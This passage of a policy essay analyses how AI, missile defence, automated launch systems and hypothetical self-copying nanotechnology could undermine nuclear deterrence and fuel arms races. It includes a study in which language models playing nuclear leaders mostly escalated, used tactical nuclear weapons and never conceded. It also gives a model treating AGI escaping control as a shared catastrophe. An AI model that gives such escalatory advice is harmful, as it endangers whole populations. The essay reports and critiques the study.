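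AI could predict a missile's path faster and help design lighter, cheaper interceptors. It could also help tell warheads from decoys, which is the hardest part of missile defense. But software has to learn what decoys look like from data that a rival controls, such as its missile tests, and a rival that knows it is being watched can alter those tests to mislead the software. Because interceptors in orbit circle the Earth, only a small share of them would be within reach of a launch site at any moment.

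The easiest way for an attacker to counter a missile shield is to add decoys and warheads. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would travel under any such shield. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a shield that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

### Disrupting command

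A surviving missile deters only if somebody can order its launch. The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. An attacker could try to destroy or break into them.

AI does little to help an attacker physically destroy command bunkers. Some are about 700 metres underground, and even an enemy that knows exactly where they are may be unable to destroy them with a direct nuclear hit. AI could help a lot with hacking, which Winter-Levy considers both the most plausible way for AI to threaten retaliation and the hardest to assess. Pimpale thinks an outright takeover of a warning system is unlikely, but expects that attackers could use software flaws found by AI to confuse or delay the system, or to reduce operators' confidence in it. A delay of even an hour might help an attacker who was also hunting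 missile-carrying trucks and submarines.

States protect these networks with duplicate channels, different software and, in places, equipment that isn't digital. An attacker can't rehearse on the real network, since an intrusion might look like the start of a nuclear attack. Some states have also arranged to retaliate even if their leaders are dead or unreachable. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, also called Perimeter. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes it as a system that monitored Soviet soil for signs of a nuclear explosion and checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

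### Whether all of it could work at once

Pimpale argues that AI could put nuclear retaliation at risk mainly by lowering costs. In Pimpale's view, disarming a major nuclear power has always been physically possible but prohibitively expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If AI does most of the design and engineering and the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, while a rival without good AI still pays $1 million per missile, the rival spends ten times as much as the defender. The country with better AI could then afford the combination of satellites, drones and interceptors. More accurate missiles would also allow smaller warheads, and Pimpale thinks a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the moral barrier to launching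 one.

The cost estimates don't fully support this. Pimpale predicts a tenfold fall and cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for nothing, production would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of the present total, so production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent to reach a tenfold fall. Some of that reduction is plausible, since a device that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But at today's accuracy, ten interceptors at $100,000 each would cost as much as the $1 million missile, and a few good decoys would again make defence cost more than attack. Interceptors would have to become much more accurate as well as cheaper. Pimpale's argument is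 stronger for a state that strikes first, because it has to intercept only the missiles its strike missed.

The case that a retaliatory force would survive rests on how many separate attacks must all succeed. Suppose an attacker performs extraordinarily well, with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of six submarines and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 missile trucks. If the chances are independent, it has only a 27 per cent chance of destroying everything. Failures might instead share a cause, such as a decoy that fools the same software everywhere. Complete success would then be more likely, but a failure could leave dozens of missiles intact.

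Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes two further arguments, which Lalwani and Winter-Levy discuss. AI can help the defender plan deceptions as well as help the attacker see through them, and some of the search problems may be too hard to compute even for extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy is not sure about the second argument. The first seems stronger, because a leader who is told that the software has found every missile must also believe that it has identified every decoy, and would have to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons without any way to test that belief beforehand.

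This reasoning assumes that a first strike must be perfect to be worth attempting. American policy has long been to destroy as much of an enemy's arsenal as possible, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that thinks this way might attempt an imperfect strike. In the example above, about one truck survives on average, and missile defence might cope with that. But there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one submarine survives, and no defence in prospect could cope with 200 warheads. Retaliation therefore looks fairly safe for states with quiet submarines, and much less so for a state such as North Korea, which has few long-range missiles to find.

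This conclusion might not hold if AI improves faster than a rival can respond. Most countermeasures take time to put in place, so the rival could be temporarily vulnerable. Winter-Levy notes that rivals would see new satellites and interceptors being built, but might not notice that the United States had become much better at analysing data it already collected.

### Acting on the fear

A 27 per cent chance of complete success would deter almost any attacker, but a government that believed it had a 27 per cent chance of losing its whole arsenal would still be alarmed. New submarines take many years to build, so a government that waits for proof that its arsenal is vulnerable may start building them too late.

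States are therefore likely to respond to forecasts. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that the risks countries take in adding AI to their nuclear forces depend on their beliefs about technical progress as well as on the progress itself. In the 1950s, Americans mistakenly feared that the Soviet Union led in bombers and missiles, and according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), those fears contributed to the Cuban missile crisis.

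Pimpale expects frightened states to build more weapons, shorten the time they allow for decisions, and threaten each other's satellites and chip supplies. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the dangers if states come to believe that advanced AI would let a rival dominate them.

Some of this behaviour is already visible, though AI is not clearly the cause. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and the United States is planning a much larger missile shield, the Golden Dome. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that China is on course to grow its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. China's motives remain uncertain, according to Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

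Some steps that protect a state's ability to retaliate also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. A state may drive its missile trucks faster, but faster trucks crash more often. If it fears interception, it may send fewer messages to its forces, and if it fears losing its leaders, it may let junior officers launch nuclear weapons.

### Decision time and automation

A state that doubts its missiles will survive can plan to fire them before the enemy's warheads land. This policy, launch on warning, leaves leaders roughly 15 to 30 minutes to decide whether an attack is real. AI Frontiers warns that hypersonic gliders could cut this to less than ten minutes. The gliders can manoeuvre around sensors, so the defender detects them later than ordinary long-range missiles, even though they are not much faster.

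Software that sorts warning data quickly might give leaders back some of that time, but they might also trust it too much. People under stress tend to accept a machine's answer over their own judgment, which is known as automation bias. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a computer's warning, and an officer might be less likely to doubt a more impressive computer. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball adds that an algorithm may give commanders a menu of options that leaves out the more creative ways to end a crisis.

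In November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls this a valuable first step but says that much work remains. Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks, and in 2026 they found that the Pentagon treats it as a low priority. Some work continues, such as protecting command networks from hackers, but the department is mainly adopting AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. China seems to have similar priorities. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

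The 2024 agreement was easy to reach because neither leader wanted to hand over the decision. Britain and France have made similar commitments in some form, but Russia has not. Kimball considers the principle necessary but insufficient, since governments have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold each other to it. The principle also covers only the final order, so a president could keep full control of that order and still give it because software had mistaken a flock of birds for an attack.

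### Language models in simulated crises

If leaders ask AI for advice in a crisis, the advice becomes a source of risk. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

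On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Sometimes an "accident" replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced was told. Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline.

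| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened or began strategic nuclear war | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Wins against other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 8 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 4 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 6 of 12 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. This figure, which news reports emphasised, is a share of games rather than decisions, so a single use in a game averaging 16 turns was enough to count. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that the accident rule raised to the maximum.

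After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed off only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Deadlines made GPT-5.2 more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline.

The rules explain part of this. The side that acted more aggressively on a turn gained territory, so conceding meant losing it, and a large enough lead won the game. More seriously, the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A side that launched alone could win, and two games ended with a winning nuclear strike at the deadline. The game therefore largely omits the retaliation that makes a real first strike suicidal, and it can't show whether models would respect a secure second strike. All the players were models, so the results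 also don't show that people would have behaved better under the same rules. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

The effect of deadlines is more worrying than the headline figure, because it suggests that a model that gives restrained advice in ordinary testing might give very different advice when a leader has fifteen minutes left. Payne can't fully separate this effect from the content of the scenarios.

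### Automated threats

A government might also automate its nuclear forces to make a threat more believable. A threat to attack a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer can be programmed to carry it out anyway, so handing it the decision commits the government to the threat, much as throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken commits a driver to going straight.

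Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether this works on people in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked its forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version President Putin kept control of the decision to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch the weapons automatically.

In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat by 12.3 percentage points, and the perceived chance of an accidental launch by over 13 points. The share of people strongly opposed to defying Russia rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. The second experiment used about 1,060 people and removed a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia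 was no longer statistically significant.

In the third experiment, 117 members of Parliament considered both versions. Automation made them about 9 points less willing to defy Russia, yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, or that an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse for backing down.

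Participants in all three experiments were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real government would have to persuade its enemies of this, and they might well suspect a bluff. The results still give some reason to worry about the rapid land grabs that Kroenig feared. Unlike Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee retaliation after an attack on the Soviet Union, the system in the experiments would protect a conquest. It could also start a nuclear war by mistaking an ordinary flight for an attack.

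## Fast build-up and the value of a lead: predicted nanotechnology and AI

A retaliatory force that is safe from a rival today may not be safe next month if the rival can quickly multiply its weapons. Nuclear arsenals took decades to grow to tens of thousands of warheads, so a state that fell a few months behind was only slightly weaker and had time to respond. If a new technology let arsenals grow much faster, a lead of a few months could decide which state prevails.

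The value of a head start depends on how fast forces grow. If both states' forces double every d days and one state starts t days earlier, its forces will be 2^(t/d) times as large as the other's. When forces double once a year, a month's head start gives a lead of about 6 per cent. When they double every three days, the same head start makes one state's forces about 1,000 times as large, and neither state can safely wait to see what the other does.

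### Machines that copy themselves

Molecular manufacturing would be an extreme case of fast build-up, because its machines would build more of themselves. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, argued that this would make an arms race between equals unstable, because a state could gain a significant advantage by surging ahead in numbers or by reaching the next generation of weapons first.

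Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, imagined production in three stages. Microscopic machines would copy themselves until they ran short of material or energy, then build larger production systems, which would build the weapons. He suggested that an advanced machine might copy itself in as little as 15 minutes and a whole build-up might take a day. Early machines would be slower and need special conditions, such as vats of fluid.

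Each generation that a state loses puts it at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage. With a copying time of 15 minutes, an hour's delay is four generations, or 16 to 1. Suppose two states each begin with one kilogram of machines and enough material for about a million tonnes, but the second starts an hour later. The first state reaches the limit after 30 doublings, or seven and a half hours, when the second has about 67,000 tonnes. The second catches up an hour later, unless the first has already attacked.

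Gubrud thought even an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike. A government that suspected its rival of starting a build-up would therefore have to start its own within minutes, on whatever evidence it had. A government that was ahead would know its advantage was about to disappear. Each state would have to fear its rival's factories as well as its weapons, whereas the homeowner and burglar in Schelling's example feared only each other's guns.

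Real rivals would be unequal, and Gubrud thought this would make matters worse. A state with slower machines or less territory might begin its build-up in secret to gain an early lead, then feel it had to use that lead before losing it. An established power that saw a newcomer growing quickly might attack to stop it.

The build-up would also increase the advantage of a surprise attack. Both states would send weapons and sensors into places that nobody owns, mainly the oceans and orbit. Gubrud expected that tiny sensors throughout the sea would leave missile submarines nowhere to hide. The opposing forces would be mixed together at close range, and an attacker could order all its units to fire at the same instant. The victim could program its units to fire back, but a warning can't travel faster than light, so units could be hit before it reached them.

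If two fleets in orbit have beam weapons and their nearest opposing units are 100 metres apart, a beam crosses that distance in a third of a microsecond, while a warning takes about 3,300 microseconds to reach a unit 1,000 kilometres away. The attacker's advantage increases as the fleets grow and the distances between enemies shrink. Gubrud thinks land borders would be somewhat safer, because a weapon would still need time to travel from the border to its target.

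Nuclear weapons might restrain such a war for a while. Gubrud thought nanotechnology could eventually make them less effective by providing deep shelters for whole populations, interceptors in almost any number, and insect-sized saboteurs to disable missiles. But a threatened state could respond by building more nuclear weapons, possibly millions. He was unsure whether even that would keep commanders calm while their forces at sea and in orbit were so exposed.

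### Comparison with the nuclear arms race

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a think tank that Mike Treder co-founded, also expected a nanotechnology race to be less stable than the nuclear one. Treder (2005) argued in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* that nuclear weapons need large research programmes and industrial plants, which other states can track. A nanotechnology programme would be harder to see, and it could test designs quickly and cheaply and then produce vast numbers of weapons overnight, so a state could hardly know what its neighbour would have in a few weeks. Treder also thought that more states would probably have the technology and that attacks would leave less time to respond.

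Treder also expected that countries able to make everything they needed from local materials would trade less and so have less reason to stay on good terms. The Cold War gives this argument little support, since the United States and the Soviet Union traded very little and still did not fight. His point about tracking is stronger, because a secret start is most valuable when forces grow quickly, and he was describing a technology that would grow quickly and be easy to hide. He allowed that uncertainty about an enemy's strength might encourage caution, but thought it could also tempt states to strike early to stop the technology from spreading.

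These writers assumed very different speeds. Treder described portable appliances that would produce their own weight in goods every day. If they only copied themselves, their number would double daily, and an hour's head start would give a lead of only 3 per cent. A state would need a four-day head start to gain the 16-to-1 advantage that Gubrud's machines would give in an hour. Four days would give governments time to act and to talk to each other, although a week's delay would still leave a state behind by 128 to 1.

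### Whether anyone could build it, or win with it

Nobody has built a machine of this kind in the nearly three decades since Gubrud wrote. He said then that no country was close to doing so and that a working system would be enormously complicated. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix listed a fast arms race leading to global war among the dangers, but said that nobody knew how long molecular manufacturing would take to start spreading exponentially.

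Scientists have disagreed about whether this kind of nanotechnology is possible. Drexler argued from physics and chemistry that machines could place molecules precisely enough to build almost any stable structure. The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley replied that the machine's fingers would be too large to control every atom in a reaction and would stick to the atoms they moved. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council found that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately such systems would work, and recommended experiments.

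Bacteria are the best evidence that molecular machinery can copy itself quickly. Some divide about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, so Gubrud's figure of 15 minutes is not absurd. But those conditions include warmth and plenty of food, and bacteria make only more bacteria. They are much weaker evidence that a machine could copy itself that fast from ordinary raw materials and then build missiles.

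Gubrud doubted that any state would gain a decisive lead. He expected the cost of development to fall steeply with time, so a country that couldn't afford to be first might still be only a few years behind. He thought nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until the new machines were very refined, and even then he doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal. Leaders of a democracy, he thought, would probably be unwilling to start even a non-nuclear war against a large country without provocation. He also expected the states at risk to be hurrying to catch up in the meantime.

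None of this made him more optimistic about the arms race. He thought the most compelling reason to expect a race was that rivals would fear a decisive lead and want to prevent anyone from gaining one.

### The same arithmetic for AI

Gubrud thought that advanced AI could create the same dangers without molecular manufacturing. In his view, the number of people available limits how many weapons a country can build more than materials or technology do. People also tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. If AI could replace them in every mine, factory and design office, the whole production system could in principle copy itself, though much more slowly than molecular machines could.

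No country has an economy like that, so researchers can't measure its doubling time, but they can measure how quickly AI software improves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach a given level of capability with about a sixth of the compute needed a year earlier. At that rate, a lead of m months gives an efficiency advantage of 6^(m/12), which is about 1.8 to 1 for a four-month lead.

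If progress were twice as fast, each year would bring two years' gains. Efficiency would rise 36-fold a year, and the same four-month lead would give a 3.3-to-1 advantage.

| What is growing | Assumed doubling time | Head start needed for a 16-to-1 advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud's advanced machines | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| Treder's appliances, if they copy themselves | 1 day | 4 days |
| AI efficiency, rising 36-fold a year | 2.3 months | About 9 months |
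| AI efficiency, rising sixfold a year | 4.6 months | About 19 months |

Even the faster AI race leaves governments months to notice that they are behind. But these figures hold only if both sides improve at the same rate. Suppose a leader with a four-month head start begins improving 36-fold a year, perhaps because its best unreleased model is doing much of the research, while its rival continues at sixfold. After a year, the leader's advantage has grown from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of about 11. The most important factor is therefore whether rivals get the same speed-up, which depends partly on how soon they can copy the leader's models.

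### From better software to stronger armed forces

In Gubrud's example, a 16-to-1 advantage means 16 times as many weapons, whereas a 1.8-to-1 advantage in AI efficiency means only that the leader can do with one chip what takes its rival 1.8. A rival could cancel that advantage by having 1.8 times as many chips. The advantage also doesn't make the leader's model 1.8 times as good at designing weapons or planning a battle, because each further step in capability usually takes several times as much compute as the last.

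A country with better models must then use them to build better forces. Suppose that a new missile takes ten years, three for design and seven for building factories, testing, production and training crews. If AI finished the design overnight, the other seven years of work would remain. AI might speed up that work too, but factories need machinery and materials, and AI can't shorten the time a missile spends in flight during a test. Armed forces must also work out how to use what they have bought, as the British navy's early view of aircraft carriers shows.

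Historical research that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite supports this caution. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied earlier technologies with uses across the economy and judged it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength still depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has progressed too slowly to produce them in overwhelming numbers.

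Hacking is the main exception. A model that finds flaws in a rival's networks needs no new factory, and its owner could use it within days of training it. A short lead in AI could therefore matter soon in cyber operations while making little difference to the number of missiles or submarines. This difference would shrink over several years, because a state with much better AI could also automate its factories sooner.

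### Whether progress is speeding up

The best evidence on acceleration comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic, a leading American AI company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they examined performance data for released and unreleased models, as well as compute and staffing records, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

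The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Many of the tasks had clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

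Doubling the pace of AI progress would take more than twice the labour, according to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a personal essay by a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment. Progress comes from better algorithms and more compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally, so progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times as much labour.

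Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra's final guess is that AI makes each researcher about ten times as productive, while Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. If better models speed up research further, a simple extrapolation would reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. By Cotra's reasoning, a lead could also be worth more. If algorithms now improve three times as fast as the sixfold rate implies, a four-month lead is worth 6 to 1, compared with 3.3 to 1 if the rate doubles.

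The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, and notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. The rate of improvement in Anthropic's models rose by a similar amount in late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links a clear acceleration to the reasoning models of 2024, and warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

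This explanation is partly compatible with METR's, because METR also thought that other factors mattered more in late 2025 and that AI's contribution became dominant later. Outsiders can't settle the remaining disagreement because Anthropic redacted the reasons for that conclusion. The cause of the speed-up matters for deterrence. If it was a training method, rivals can adopt the method and speed up too, as Anthropic seems to have done after OpenAI. If it was Anthropic's own best models, the company can keep the advantage for as long as it keeps those models to itself.

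In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before developers train it to solve problems and follow instructions. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

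That does not mean OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the measure leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader indices of capability show no matching break in the trend. METR suggested in December that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

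The jump may also be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got two years of ordinary research gains at once. OpenAI's president had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI catching up with its own earlier trend and probably won't continue for long.

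These disputes would make it hard for a rival government to know how far behind it is. METR had 11 weeks of access and still could not determine whether the speed-up was slight or nearly threefold. When METR's range is applied to the sixfold rate, a four-month lead becomes an advantage of between 1.9 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. A government that plans for the worst would assume the higher ratio.

### The "suicide region"

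Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the dangers of advanced AI will not restrain a race. Some people hope they will, much as the dangers of nuclear war restrained the superpowers. Tan's model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work, which Tan expects will let its first owner dominate everyone else.

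For the nuclear case, let V be the prize for a successful first strike, I the cost of making it, π the chance that it destroys the enemy's arsenal, and D the damage from retaliation if it fails. Striking is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I on average, and Tan gives waiting a value of 0 because the state survives. A first strike therefore pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

The more damage retaliation would do, the larger the prize must be. If the enemy's weapons can survive an attack, π is low and the required prize becomes enormous.

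In the AGI race, π is the chance that the new system does what its makers intend, and D is the damage if it escapes their control. The state that deploys first gets πV − (1 − π)D − I, as before. But an AI catastrophe would not spare the state that waited. That state loses the prize and still faces the danger, so waiting is worth −(1 − π)D. The same term appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

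V > I / π

The table sets I at 1 and D at 100.

| Chance of success | Prize needed to justify a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to justify deploying AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 102 | 2 |
| 10% | 910 | 10 |

Increasing D to 1,000 would raise the nuclear figures to between about 112 and 9,010 but leave the AGI figures unchanged. The middle column also gives the prize at which deploying AGI would be worth its own risk. When the prize is between the two figures in a row, each state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the suicide region, and it widens as the catastrophe gets larger.

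The problem gets worse when a state thinks its system is safer than its rival's, because it can then believe that deploying first protects everyone. With these numbers, a state that believes its chance of success is just one percentage point higher than its rival's would see no net loss from going first, so it would deploy for any prize, however small.

Much of the contrast comes from what Tan assumes about the rival. In the nuclear case the rival never attacks a state that waits, whereas in the AGI case it is certain to deploy. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q. Waiting is then worth −q(1 − π)D, and deploying first pays if

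V > (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π

This gives Tan's AGI result when q is 1 and the nuclear result when q is 0. With a 10 per cent chance of success, the required prize is 10 if the rival is certain to deploy, 100 if it is 90 per cent likely to, and 460 if it is 50 per cent likely to. Deterrence therefore begins to return as soon as there is a real chance that the rival will hold back.

Tan accepts that restraint is possible before a race begins, citing a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides hold back if the likely damage exceeds the advantage of being first. The suicide region describes a race already under way, with a rival that will not stop. It therefore explains well why believing in a race is dangerous, but it does not show that states must believe they are in one. Much depends on how likely each government thinks the other is to move, as with Ellsberg's threshold for a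 nuclear first strike.

### Whether the winner takes all

Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. If the loser receives a share S of the prize, the threshold rises to I / ((1 − 2S)π), and with equal shares no prize is large enough to justify rushing. But a small share has little effect. With a 90 per cent chance of success and D at 100, the loser would have to receive about 48 per cent of the prize to eliminate the suicide region. Tan proposes treaties to share the gains and a bond that a developer would forfeit for deploying without a safety certificate. By Tan's calculation, the bond would have to be twice the damage from a catastrophe, which nobody could afford.

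Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to reach AGI would dominate the others. A very advanced system might overwhelm a country that had only today's models, but not one whose models were slightly less advanced. The leader would need a wide lead, but catching up may be easier than pushing ahead, and a state that feared defeat could steal the leader's model or sabotage its project. Very fast self-improvement might create a wide lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its system, in which case no state would win.

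They model the case for racing as a game between two states. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each, racing alone 4, being left behind 0, and a mutual race 2. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. They then cut the value of racing alone to 3 because of their doubts about domination, and the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers. They conclude that racing is no longer always the better choice.

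That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because on the revised numbers racing and restraint are equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is better if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore do slightly better to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact values, and their stronger argument is that one state's restraint makes the other less likely to race. They also expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own. If those benefits raised the payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a state would do better to hold back as long as it thought the chance of its rival racing was below one half.

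The American nuclear monopoly, the closest historical test of a winner-takes-all race, did not bring domination. From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and a few prominent people urged it to use or threaten force while it could. The Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the United States responded to the blockade with an airlift rather than force.

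The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had atomic bombs, partly because it had not yet built enough of them. It had about nine in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, too few to be sure of defeating such a large country, and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in response. Most American leaders also did not want to start another world war. Both reasons fit Gubrud's doubts about whether a leading state would use its advantage.

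The comparison is limited because an atomic bomb could not design a better bomb or run the factory that made it, whereas advanced AI might do both. An AI leader that waited, as the United States did during its nuclear monopoly, might therefore pull further ahead. The end of that monopoly did not bring safety. Gubrud drew his warning from the next 13 years, when both countries had nuclear weapons and the United States still planned to strike first if a major war looked inevitable.

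The Americans also misjudged how long their lead would last. In 1948 their intelligence agencies thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, but that was almost four years too late.

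## Whether a rival's programme can be verified

American intelligence agencies misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb because they could see very little of the programme that built it. A state with so little information still has to decide how much to build. Suppose that facing a rival's secret build-up unprepared would be ten times as bad for the state as building the weapons to match it. The state does better to build whenever it puts the chance of a secret build-up above 10 per cent, so it will often arm against weapons that don't exist. Its rival then notices the new weapons, or suspects them, and makes the same calculation.

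A state that finds no evidence of a rival's weapons programme may still believe that one exists. American intelligence concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, report that this conclusion was almost entirely presumption. Iraq had hidden such programmes well in the past, so analysts did not expect to find much evidence. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996.

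A state that can check on its rival has less need to assume the worst, and both would save money by agreeing on limits. Yet Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Coe and Vaynman think the main obstacle is that monitoring reveals too much. Sometimes any monitoring thorough enough to assure a state that its rival isn't arming would also reveal enough to help that state attack or outbuild the rival.

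### A deal without inspections

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm and the other watches it with satellites, spies and intercepted messages. The first state promises not to arm, and in return the watcher concedes more on whatever they are disputing. If the watcher catches the state cheating, the concessions stop. A deal without inspections is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

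The symbols have these meanings:

- k is the cost of trying to arm for one period.
- λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within the period.
- τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus from a deal, meaning what the two states together save by avoiding arming and conflict. It is also the most that the watcher can offer as a reward.
- G is the gain from arming successfully: the value to the state of having the new weapon, minus the value of its position if the watcher catches and punishes it.
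- δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states give to the next period compared with this one.

The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, because the reward disappears once the cheating comes to light. This happens either when the cheating succeeds and the new weapon becomes known, or when the watcher detects it first. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

If a period is a year, with δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05, S = 0.5 and G = 3, the temptation is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.22. The expected loss is 0.045 + 0.405τ, so the watcher needs a detection chance of about 0.43 for the loss to match the temptation.

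| Gain from arming (G) | Chance of detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 7 | No level is enough |

This kind of monitoring therefore fails when the prize is decisive enough. When G is 7, the deal collapses even if the monitor is certain to detect cheating by the end of the year. By then the cheater has a one in ten chance of already having the weapon, and the reward it would lose is too small to outweigh that chance.

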